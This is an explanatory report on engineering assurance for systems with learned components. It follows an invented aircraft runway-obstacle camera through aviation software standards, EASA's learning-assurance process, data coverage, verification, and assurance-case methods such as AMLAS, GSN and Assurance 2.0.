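# Engineering practices for assuring AI-enabled systems

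## Why do AI-enabled systems need different assurance from ordinary software?

An AI-enabled system is a system, such as an aircraft, a medical device or a command post, in which a component that learned its behaviour from data performs at least one function. Most of the system consists of conventionally engineered parts, such as sensors, wiring, displays and software that programmers wrote line by line. Engineers have decades of practice in justifying reliance on such software, but in doing so they often assume that somebody designed its behaviour and can explain it. That assumption fails for a learned component, so engineers have to justify relying on it partly in other ways.

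Definitions of "AI-enabled system" vary. Holmes (2025) uses Felderer and Ramler's definition, a software-based system with both AI and traditional components. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, defines these systems by the tasks they perform, such as analysing images or controlling a vehicle. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, singles out systems that are hard to test, without strictly defining AI. These are systems whose computations are opaque, unpredictable, sensitive to small changes in input or dependent on training data.

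The structural definition is the most useful to an engineer because it shows where ordinary methods stop applying. The AI component is the learned model together with the ordinary software that feeds it and handles its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws the same boundary in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of them. Developers run labelled examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the label, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error.

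### A runway camera, and some terms

In an invented example, a fleet of airliners carries a camera aid that warns pilots on approach when an aircraft, vehicle, person or large animal is on the runway. Ordinary software crops and scales each picture, a learned model turns the picture into a score, and ordinary software sounds a warning if the score passes a threshold. The fleet makes 1,000,000 approaches a year. The runway is occupied on 1 approach in 10,000, or 100 times a year, and the aid must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those. At that limit, the aid would miss one occupied runway per century across the fleet, or one per 100 million approaches. A plain accuracy score would not show whether the aid meets this requirement, because an aid with a dead camera that never gave a warning would still be right on 99.99% of approaches.

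Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system will do what its makers claim in its intended use. It includes verification, which checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements and the system built to them serve the real need. For example, an aid that warns pilots of occupied runways would never miss one if it sounded on every approach. It would pass verification against a limit on missed warnings but fail validation, because pilots would soon ignore it.

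The claim must also specify the conditions it covers. Engineers call the declared conditions under which a system or component is meant to work its operational design domain. For the camera aid, these might be paved runways, by day or night, with at least three kilometres of visibility. The claim has to hold throughout that domain, including when the sun is low behind wet tarmac, but it doesn't extend beyond it. EASA asks for a broad description of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the AI component, because the detailed one determines what data the developers must collect.

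### How engineers assure conventional software

Aviation has the most developed version of the conventional method, which starts from the harm a failure could cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), relates the probability of a failure to its severity. Software complicates this calculation because it does not wear out, and engineers cannot count its failures as they count worn bearings. Instead, they control how rigorously people write and check it.

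The software standard for airliners is DO-178C, published in 2011. Holloway writes in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper, that compliance with its predecessor had by then been the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, from Mobility Engineering Tech, describes the standard's five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, with multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Each level has its own objectives for requirements, design, coding, traceability and verification.

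Engineers then break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, break those into requirements for each item of hardware or software, and write code to meet them. At every step they show that the lower-level requirements together cover the one above. They test in the reverse order, from item to system to aircraft.

A wheels-up warning shows why this gives confidence. Suppose the aircraft requirement is that the crew must never unknowingly land with the wheels up. The system requirement is a horn that sounds below 500 feet unless the landing gear is locked down. The software requirement is to check two inputs, altitude and gear status, and the code does just that. A tester tries 499, 500 and 501 feet with the gear locked and unlocked, which makes six tests. There are thousands of possible inputs, but anyone who reads the code can see that 300 feet takes the same branch as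 499.

DO-178C requires more rigour at higher levels. From Level C upwards, tests must execute every statement in the program, as Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision, and Level A adds proof that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. These requirements make it hard for the program to contain behaviour that nobody requested or examined, though they don't measure reliability directly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that traditional software can be assured "because we know exactly how it works".

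### What breaks when a component learns

The first steps of the ladder work for the camera aid. "Warn pilots of an occupied runway" is a reasonable aircraft requirement, as is the limit of 1 miss in 10,000 for the system. The next step down, "recognise an obstacle", is difficult because a programmer would have to specify which patterns of pixels are obstacles. A fuel truck three kilometres away may fill a few dozen pixels. Their values change with sun, rain, paint and angle, and a tyre mark or the shadow of a cloud can produce much the same values. People recognise the truck but cannot state the rule they use, which is a large part of why developers turned to machine learning.

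Requiring the aid to spot obstacles as well as a pilot does would be too vague. The Department of Defense advises against requirements of this form, such as a system that "detects targets as well as humans". The wording doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one, or with people at their peak or over a long shift.

Examples therefore take the place of the missing requirement, and their quality affects safety. The National Academies distinguish soundness (each example is a legitimate input) from completeness (the examples cover all the inputs that could occur), and find completeness much harder to manage. No data set holds every scenario, and none can include photographs of events that have not happened yet. For the camera aid, a perfectly representative sample of one year's flying would contain a million approaches but only 100 occupied runways. Developers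 usually want training data that statistically resemble conditions in the field, but the Department of Defense warns that this resemblance is insufficient, and may even be counterproductive, when a system must work on very rare events.

Learned AI also lacks traceability. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the chain from aircraft requirement to implementation and concludes that for learned AI "those links are broken". A neural network may hold thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, and no engineer can identify the one that represents a truck. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) makes the same point about the flow-down of requirements and adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

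Code coverage also loses its value as evidence, though this is less obvious. The software that runs a neural network is mostly a short set of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph executes nearly every statement in it. The aid could therefore come close to the Level C coverage target after one test that showed almost nothing about how it handles trucks.

The FAA expects engineers to keep applying conventional methods to the hardware and software that run the trained network. These methods can show that the on-board computer runs the network faithfully, but not that the network itself is correct. Failure analysis is also less effective, because engineers normally list the ways an item can fail and trace the effects of each, and they may not be able to identify a learned model's odd behaviours in advance. EASA proposes to address these problems with a W-shaped development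 process, which adds checks on the data and the learning to the usual sequence.

### Why testing cannot simply take over

The Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components, so testers may not be able to compensate for code that doesn't show why a component behaves as it does. The department cites unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, complexity and opacity, high-dimensional parameter spaces, and complicated dependence on training data. It adds that developers change these systems quickly, so a test result may describe a version no longer in use.

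A model whose weights are frozen before release, which the FAA calls "learned" as opposed to "learning" AI, is a fixed, deterministic algorithm, so the same pixels give the same score every time. It is unpredictable in the sense that engineers have no theory for predicting the score without running the model. The model is also sensitive to small changes in its input, which makes failures hard to reproduce because no two aircraft approaches produce identical pixels and testers cannot recreate exactly the input that caused a failure.

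Dimensionality makes it impractical to test every combination of conditions. If we describe an approach to the runway by ten conditions (sun angle, rain, distance, type of obstacle and so on), each with five settings, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Flying each of them once would take the whole fleet nearly ten years.

A large number of possible inputs does not by itself rule out adequate testing. Ordinary software cannot be tested exhaustively either, since a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. The Department of Defense uses "comprehensive testing" to mean something more modest, which requires testers to be able to describe the range of conditions in which the system performs acceptably, interpolate between the points they tested, and extrapolate beyond them. Testers can do this for an aircraft because its performance changes smoothly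 over a stated range of altitudes and speeds, and where it does not, such as near the speed of sound, they can use physics to anticipate the change.

For many learned models, no theory predicts where performance will change sharply, as aerodynamics does for aircraft near the speed of sound. Failures may be scattered across the whole range of conditions rather than concentrated at its edges. A camera aid that detects a truck at two kilometres and at one kilometre may miss it at one and a half. Standard statistical test plans assume a smooth response between test points, so they tend to make such a component look more predictable than it is. The department therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately and to search for failures between the planned test points.

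This seems to be the main difference from ordinary software, more than opacity or size. The wheels-up horn also changes its output abruptly, at 500 feet, but a programmer put that change there and the requirement specifies the altitude. Six tests could stand for thousands of cases because the code gave a reason to expect the other cases to behave the same way. For the camera aid, each test is evidence about the case tested and, to an uncertain degree, about similar cases. The number of tests needed to support a figure such as 1 in 10,000 is a separate statistical question.

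### Rule-based AI

The same reasoning explains why the Department of Defense guidebook leaves what it calls procedural AI out of its special guidance. This category includes expert systems that apply chains of if-then rules, theorem provers, and conventional grammar checkers. For testing purposes, these are "just software". People wrote them in readable programming languages to carry out methods that people understand, so requirements can still be traced to code and standard software tests still apply. The distinction is between written and learned behaviour, regardless of which systems are labelled "AI".

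In June 2026, by contrast, EASA (2026) released for comment a new issue of its guidance that extends to symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since EASA had already said in 2024 that it was not targeting rule-based algorithms it has certified. Some caution is also reasonable, because a system of ten thousand interacting rules can surprise the people who wrote it. But an engineer can still find and correct the rule that fired, whereas a neural network has no such rule to correct.

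### A system in a use

Everything so far concerns a component, and a component cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover compares an AI model to a hard disk. The disk has a known error rate, but whether it is safe depends on the system built with it. A system that stores a hospital's only copy of its patient records on that disk is unsafe. Good components do not guarantee a good system either, because accidents often come from unanticipated interactions between components, according to the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety*.

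The camera aid shows that the same error rate can be tolerable in one use and unacceptable in another. Suppose the model exactly reaches its limit of one miss in 100 million approaches. As an adviser, it leaves one crew a century without a warning, but that crew can still look out of the window, and an air traffic controller is still watching the runway. If the same model instead controls an automatic landing that goes ahead whenever the score is low, with nobody else checking, each miss may be a collision. For two-hour flights, that is one in 200 million flight hours, five times the customary ceiling for a catastrophic failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. The comparison assumes that pilots look out as carefully with the aid as without it, which may not be true.

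Regulators build the distinction into their rules. EASA distinguishes between AI that supports a human who decides and acts, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that acts with little or no oversight. In its 2024 guidance, it also said that it would at first accept supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that the camera aid uses, only outside the two strictest assurance levels. An advisory camera might qualify on those terms, but a camera system that controlled the landing alone would not. Similarly, Department of Defense officials accredit a model or data set only for an intended use.

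Bloomfield and Rushby go further, arguing that engineers should pursue the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI", by treating the learned component as an untrusted black box with independent checks around it. This is a persuasive design principle for a system like the camera aid, where learning supplies only the perception, but engineers still need evidence about the model. The figure of one miss in 100 million came from multiplying the model's miss rate by the frequency of occupied runways, so it depends on a credible miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that a check on perception may itself need AI.

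The system-level view does change the claim that engineers have to defend. The claim must specify the aircraft, the operating conditions, the people involved and how they rely on the output. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for. For the camera aid, applicants would have to say that its silence should not be treated as permission to land.

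## What development process do engineers follow?

Engineers who build a learned component for an aircraft extend the conventional process. They still work down from aircraft requirements and test back up to the whole aircraft, but they add a second pass down and up for the data and the learning, so EASA draws the sequence as a W. The University of York has a similar method organised around the safety argument, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has one organised around risks. All three start after someone has proposed a system that includes AI.

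### Deciding whether to use AI

*AI Engineering* (Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, 2019), written at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for US defence decision makers, starts the process earlier. The first of its eleven "foundational practices" is to make sure that the problem "both can and should be solved by AI". The team defines the outcome it needs, checks that it has data from which to infer that outcome, and then looks for a simpler solution.

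A simpler alternative to the camera aid might be to put a transponder on every airport vehicle and use ordinary software to compare each vehicle's position with the runway's edges. Engineers could assure this system by conventional means, and it would detect the fuel truck. It would miss a deer, a pedestrian or a truck with a failed transponder, so the reason to use a learned component is to detect those.

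The other ten practices concern how to run the project. Horneman and colleagues want subject experts, data scientists and data architects on the software team. They tell teams to budget heavily for cleaning, protecting and monitoring data, and to choose algorithms for the task rather than for their popularity. They recommend continuous security monitoring with built-in countermeasures, and checkpoints that let engineers recover an earlier version, trace a result or justify a decision. They say the team should keep validating its models against users' experience, design for outputs that need interpretation, and couple the parts loosely so that it can replace a model without rebuilding the rest. It should also commit staff and money for the system's whole life, and treat ethics as both a design and a policy concern.

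Horneman and colleagues base their advice on experience and present no data. They give no source for their claim that teams significantly underestimate the resources they need nine times out of ten. A manager can plan a budget from their list, but it lacks the criteria a regulator needs for judging when a step is finished. They also favour retraining models on users' feedback. EASA does not yet accept a model that keeps learning in service, so aviation engineers would have to take each retrained version back through the relevant steps of the W-shaped process.

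### Requirements and operating conditions

EASA's 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out the W-shaped development process and centres on learning assurance. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It must also generalise (work on inputs it was not trained on) and be robust (keep working when inputs are disturbed or unusual).

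The company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant, starts by writing requirements for the AI component. These cover safety, security, function and interfaces, as well as the component's ability to detect inputs from outside its domain and to record data for investigators. Next, the applicant lists the parameters of the component's operational design domain and traces them to the operating conditions of the whole system. A parameter's range may be narrower for the component than for the system if the model performs well in only part of the system's range. Occasionally it is wider, because training slightly beyond the edge can improve performance at the edge.

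Translating conditions in the world into properties of the picture is difficult. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through this for a camera that locates the runway during landing. It starts with six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, including a distance of roughly 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres from the aiming point and a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees. From these and the camera's focal length, engineers can calculate where the runway may appear in the picture. There is no such formula for weather, so engineers have to express it as ranges of contrast and brightness, with a written rationale. For the camera aid, they would similarly have to translate "at least three kilometres of visibility" into a minimum obstacle size in pixels and a minimum contrast.

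The last product of this step is a set of data quality requirements, which state where the data may come from, how people should label them, how accurate and complete they must be, and how separate the training and test data must be. Specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning then review the whole set. If later steps create new requirements, the applicant must send them to the team that assesses the system's safety.

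### Working the data step for the runway aid

In the data step, developers collect, label and clean pictures, then divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models. They keep the test set for verification, and EASA wants it to share no pictures with the other two sets when the use is safety-related. Every operation on the data must be traceable and reproducible.

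For the camera aid, suppose the developers sort pictures by four conditions:

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain, haze |
| Light | day, low sun, twilight, night |
| Runway | dry asphalt, wet asphalt, dry concrete, wet concrete |
| Obstacle | none, aircraft, vehicle, person, large animal |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 320 combinations. The developers can exclude the 40 that combine rain with a dry runway and the 20 that combine a low sun with full overcast, because these are impossible. Of the remaining 260, 208 have something on the runway.

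To find gaps, the developers count the pictures in each combination, a method EASA describes as dividing the domain into hypercubes. A year of recordings from every aircraft in the fleet would include only 100 occupied runways, so at least 108 of the 208 combinations would have no example. The real number would be higher because common combinations would recur. Taking more frames from each approach doesn't help much, since they all show the same truck in the same light. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of similar images per runway can lead a model to overfit, which means learning the particular pictures rather than the task.

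EASA also asks the applicant to confirm that the evaluation covered all pairs of domain parameters. If this means every possible pair of settings, the aid has 105 pairs, which a few dozen well-chosen pictures could cover. But those pictures might show a person at night, a person on wet asphalt, and wet asphalt at night without showing a person on wet asphalt at night. Covering all pairs is therefore a useful minimum, but a weak one when the danger comes from three conditions occurring together.

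When developers find a gap, they can stage the missing scene, for instance by standing a dummy on a closed runway on a wet night. They can also generate the scene in a simulator, or narrow the domain and tell pilots that the aid does not work at night. Cappi and colleagues restricted their domain to clear daylight because their image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made the restriction unnecessary. They also plotted how much of each picture the runway filled and found few close-up views, a shortage that might bias the model in the last moments before landing.

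Synthetic images can cover every combination in the table and still mislead if the model learns some feature of the simulator. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work, which is a large gap. EASA prefers test data from real operations, with synthetic images as a complement.

Developers also have to decide how often each combination should appear. Cappi and colleagues define a representative data set as one that covers the full ranges of the parameters and matches a specified distribution. That distribution doesn't have to match the proportions seen in a year's flying, so developers can include rare events more often. For example, they can specify that half the training pictures show obstacles, provided they record the choice and allow for it when they estimate error rates.

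Counting the examples of each condition in a table cannot reveal a condition that was left out. As a partial remedy, Cappi and colleagues suggest sorting visual cues by how much they should matter. The runway's outline is essential, tyre marks are helpful, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation is irrelevant. If analysts then find that a trained model relied on vegetation, the data probably caused that bias. EASA concluded from a research project on machine learning approval that completeness must still be assessed case by case, using several methods and, usually, extensive expert work. EASA has since published the project's final report, which was meant to identify concrete ways to meet the agency's learning-assurance objectives.

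### Training and the first verification

Before training, the applicant records the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the measure of error, the starting values and the performance it expects on each data set. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in development (a generalisation bound).

Classical learning theory supplies such a bound. It uses the number of training examples, N, and the model family's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is smaller than

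√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

If d is one million, which is low for an image model, and the developers want a gap below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 2 × 10^15 training pictures. At one picture per approach, the fleet would take about two billion years to collect them. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests deriving a bound from a large test set instead, so the assurance would depend more on testing.

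During training, developers try other settings or another type of model until performance on the validation set is good enough. They must keep the error curves and validation results, and document any later change that could alter the model's behaviour, such as pruning (removing weights) or quantisation (storing weights less precisely).

The first verification uses the test set. The applicant measures the model's performance, tests it against its requirements, and checks that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt its output. The applicant also tests the model with fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs, which testers construct to make it fail. If the developers fix the data or the training in response to the results, the old test set may no longer be valid because they have learned from it, and they may need to collect a new one. When the model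 passes, the applicant writes the final description that other engineers will use to build the on-board version.

### Why engineers verify the model twice

The model passed these tests on the developers' computers. To put it on an aircraft, engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training, convert the file to another format, and often change the arithmetic to suit a smaller processor. They then develop the software and hardware under existing standards. EASA warns that those standards do not fully cover graphics processors, whose internal timing can vary from run to run.

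Any of these changes can alter a result. If the aid warns at scores of 0.500 or above and a truck scores 0.501 on the workstation, a rounding difference of 0.002 on the aircraft can prevent the warning. Engineers therefore rerun the test set on the converted model, explain any difference in performance, and repeat the checks on disturbed and unusual inputs. They also compare the two platforms, including their mathematical libraries, unless they have verified all the model's properties on the aircraft's hardware.

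If the developers tested only the installed version, they would still discover that it missed the truck, but they would have to search the pictures, the training and the conversion for the cause.

Engineers then integrate the AI component in stages, testing it first on its intended computer and then inside its subsystem, with representative connections to the camera and other equipment. EASA adds a review of the verification work, in which the applicant confirms that the data still fit the domain, that the tests covered every requirement, and that somebody has justified each discrepancy. Engineers then use conventional methods for the complete system.

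### Turning the steps into an argument

An applicant could complete the W and have many documents but no argument connecting them to a claim about safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building that argument. The method has six stages, and engineers finish each one by filling in a reusable argument pattern. Together, the completed patterns form the safety case for the learned component.

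| AMLAS stage | Nearest part of the W | What the camera aid's safety case gains |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System requirements | The claim: the aid stays within its miss limit throughout its domain |
| Safety requirements | Component requirements and domain | Reasons why a target for the model, such as a smallest obstacle in pixels, reflects that limit |
| Data management | Data | Reasons to think the pictures cover the domain |
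| Model learning | Learning and training | Reasons for the choice of model and training method |
| Model verification | First verification | Evidence that the trained model meets its targets |
| Model deployment | Implementation, second verification, integration | Evidence that it still does so in the aircraft |

In the second stage, developers could easily skip justifying the requirements they set for the model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians in their correct positions when it is 50 metres from a crossing. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the model draw a box around each pedestrian no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They have to justify the 10% limit because, if it is wrong, the car could hit somebody even though the model passed every test.

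AMLAS also requires engineers to write down their assumptions. The argument starts from the explicit assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. For the camera aid, a reviewer could see that the limit of 1 miss in 10,000 came from elsewhere, and ask who chose it. The method requires a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake for pedestrians, lists 34 items of safety evidence. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models trained on labelled examples before release. A later adaptation, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), covers models that learn by trial and error.

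### What the joint aviation standard changes

EASA wrote its guidance while a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE was drafting a common standard for manufacturers, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The draft also uses a W-shaped process, so a team already following EASA's guidance would not have to reorder its work.

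The draft's main change is to add a layer of engineering, the "machine learning constituent", between the system and its items of software and hardware. A constituent is made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers apply the new rules to the constituent and continue to use the existing standards, including DO-178C, unchanged above and below it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, as a result, engineers have to do the second verification after integration, because they cannot establish that the installed model matches the trained one by checking each item of software or hardware separately.

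According to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the draft standard covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. Applicants cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment puts the component above Level C. At Level C and below, the number of objectives depends on how severe a failure would be. The standard does not cover security or human factors. The omission of human factors is serious for the camera aid, because its safety depends heavily on what pilots do when it gives no output.

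### Starting from risks

MITRE's process depends less on how a model is built. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps: discover what needs assuring, characterise and prioritise the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. The team repeats these steps until it reaches the assurance it wants, and records the results in an assurance plan that stays with the system for life. The plan names who is responsible for each activity, describes the system and its risks, and sets out how people will monitor the system and handle changes and incidents.

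MITRE tried the process on five systems: a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented-reality microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot. The robot finds a patient, measures vital signs by camera and enters them in the medical record. In an early analysis, the team found two hazards of particular concern: the robot might identify the wrong patient, which could lead to the wrong treatment, or it might get lost and delay care.

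In response, the engineers redesigned the software so that the robot would record one patient's signs as another's only if several unlikely, independent failures coincided. They also added a separate positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS, to check the robot's location. On the next pass they listed 58 risks for the completed system, including new ones that the added parts had introduced. Tests offline, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants indicated that the risks were adequately controlled, though the team still saw parts to improve.

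Robbins and colleagues drew five lessons from the pilots. Teams should state clearly which issues the process covers. One harm can have several causes, and one cause can lead to several harms, so a single fix may not be enough. A team can stop after any step and still have something useful, and the report from the first step had value by itself. Developers, users and AI specialists differ in vocabulary and priorities, so they need to talk a great deal. Finally, some problems have no ready metric. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough knowledge of the field in which people would use the system, which limited the validity of its outputs.

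The evidence supports using the process to find problems early, especially design problems that no test set would reveal. There is less evidence about its results. MITRE ran the pilots in its own laboratory as quick, lightweight investigations, and no team used another method for comparison. The robot's engineers planned for monitoring and change but did not put those plans into practice.

### Does following the process make the product safe?

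A company could complete every step correctly and still produce a camera aid that misses trucks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is similarly concerned that the draft joint standard puts more emphasis on how developers work than on evaluating what they deploy. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself and then show that the deployed system meets them. These requirements include the model's precision, expected error, sensitivity to changes in input, and behaviour inside and outside its domain.

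SAE International and EUROCAE replied in their slides that system-level requirements set the performance the model must reach, and that the draft limits the risk by excluding severe hazards and models that learn in service. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. EASA's W-shaped process also requires the applicant to measure the product directly, by testing the converted model for performance, stability and robustness. The objection would be much stronger against a process that consisted only of plans and reviews.

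There is a better reply, which is that measurements of a product depend on the process behind them. Suppose two companies each report that their aid missed none of 1,000 occupied runways in a test. One company ran the test once. The other tried fifty versions of its model on the same pictures and reported the best. The scores are identical, but the second says much less about new runways, and only the development records reveal the difference. The FAA's own practice is consistent with this. When Collins Aerospace sought agreement on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, it gave the FAA test results along with a description of the training data and how it had trained the network. The FAA approved a method of compliance. (Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the case, works for Collins.)

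The objection still holds against any claim that completing the W establishes a particular failure rate. Completing a conventional software process doesn't establish one either, but regulators have decades of service experience with software built that way. For learned components, EASA says that operational experience with its guidance is limited and that it has no accepted means yet of meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality. That is a good reason to keep the ceiling at Level C for now and to require evidence about the finished model as well as development records.

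## What is an assurance case, and what makes one sound?

By the end of development, the makers of the camera aid have many requirements, picture counts, test results and review records. An assurance case is the written argument that connects these to a claim about the finished aid, and it is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. A good one lets someone who did not build the aid, such as a regulator, follow the reasoning and find its weak points.

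*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before the authorities approve them. Commercial aviation has relied more on compliance with standards such as DO-178C, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interest in assurance cases there too.

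### Parts and notations

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the installed model gives the same warnings as the tested one". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that bears on a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through intermediate claims, to the claim at the top. The context is the setting in which the claims hold. An assumption is a claim accepted without support in the case. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, as quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), requires assumptions to be explicit.

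Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, in one of two notations from the 1990s. Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the London firm Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both groups drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue outside formal logic.

In GSN, a claim is a "goal" drawn as a rectangle, the way the author splits it into smaller claims is a "strategy" drawn as a parallelogram, and evidence is a "solution" drawn as a circle. Context and assumptions have their own symbols at the side. CAE has three main symbols, for claims, arguments and evidence, and authors usually write the context into the claims. An engineer can draw the same case in either notation. GSN makes the conditions attached to a claim easier to see, while CAE puts more emphasis on explaining each step of reasoning.

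### A small case for the runway aid

The top claim is that the aid misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 occupied runways. The context is its operational design domain (paved runways, day or night, at least three kilometres of visibility) and its role as an adviser to pilots who also look out of the window. As in AMLAS, the case takes the limit itself as an assumption. Four subclaims hold up the top claim:

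| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model misses fewer than 8 in 100,000 occupied runways in the test pictures | Results on pictures that the developers kept apart from training |
| The test pictures represent the occupied runways the aid will meet, and there are enough of them | Counts for each combination of conditions, a statistical analysis, and a review by pilots and airport staff |
| The installed version gives the same warnings as the tested version | A rerun of the test set on the aircraft's computer |
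| The camera, ordinary software and horn fail on fewer than 2 in 100,000 occupied runways | Conventional failure analysis and tests |

The first three subclaims together imply that the installed model will miss fewer than 8 in 100,000 occupied runways in service. Adding the 2 in 100,000 for the rest of the equipment keeps the total below the limit of 10 in 100,000. The total stays below the limit even if the two kinds of failure sometimes coincide, because any overlap would lower it.

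Suppose an airport engineer reads the case and notices that every truck in the night pictures has a flashing beacon, because the developers staged those scenes with airport vehicles and the drivers followed the rules. The model may have learned to detect beacons, in which case it could miss a truck that has lost electrical power. The test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the top claim, because the pictures may not represent the trucks the aid will have to detect.

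The engineer has found a defeater, a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite. The observation about beacons only undercuts the case, because nobody yet knows how the aid handles unlit trucks.

To find out, the developers photograph 1,000 night scenes with the beacons off, and the aid misses 30 trucks. If 2% of occupied runways involve an unlit truck at night, those misses alone come to 0.02 × 0.03, or 6 in 10,000 occupied runways. That is six times the limit, so the developers have a rebutting defeater. They have to collect more pictures, retrain the model and test it on fresh scenes, or exclude night operations from the domain. If the aid had detected the unlit trucks as reliably as the lit ones, they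 would have recorded the doubt as refuted and left the aid unchanged. In both cases, the doubt and its answer should stay in the file for the next reviewer who has the same doubt.

### Assurance 2.0

Authors of traditional cases can connect claims however they like, which makes bad steps hard to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In a later account, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow only five kinds of step:

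| Step | What it does | In the camera aid's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Warns reliably" becomes "misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 occupied runways" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Obstacles become aircraft, vehicles, people and large animals |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The installed model becomes the tested model |
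| Calculation | Derives one value from others | 8 + 2 = 10 in 100,000 |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties evidence to a claim about what was measured | The test report becomes "the model missed this many test pictures" |

They have since added a sixth, in which the author supports a claim by refuting its exact opposite.

Each step can have a side-claim stating the conditions under which the reasoning works. When the camera aid's developers add up the two miss rates, for example, their side-claim is that every miss comes from either the model or the equipment around it. A reviewer might object that a correct warning could sound too late for the pilots to climb away. The developers would then have to count late warnings as misses and keep the total within the limit.

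Bloomfield and Rushby require the subclaims and side-claim to guarantee the claim above them, while many authors accept subclaims that strongly suggest it. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this weaker standard because a step that falls short of a guarantee is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their rule forces people writing an assurance case to state the doubtful part as a claim that a reviewer can challenge. The conclusion is still uncertain because people have to judge whether the subclaims are true.

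They also separate what evidence measures from what it is useful for. In their example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes during the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the counts came only from planes that had survived. Planes hit in the engines had mostly not come back, so the engines needed the armour. The counts were correct, but the Air Force had been about to use them to support the wrong claim.

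To judge how much a piece of evidence contributes, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as one that the statistician I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

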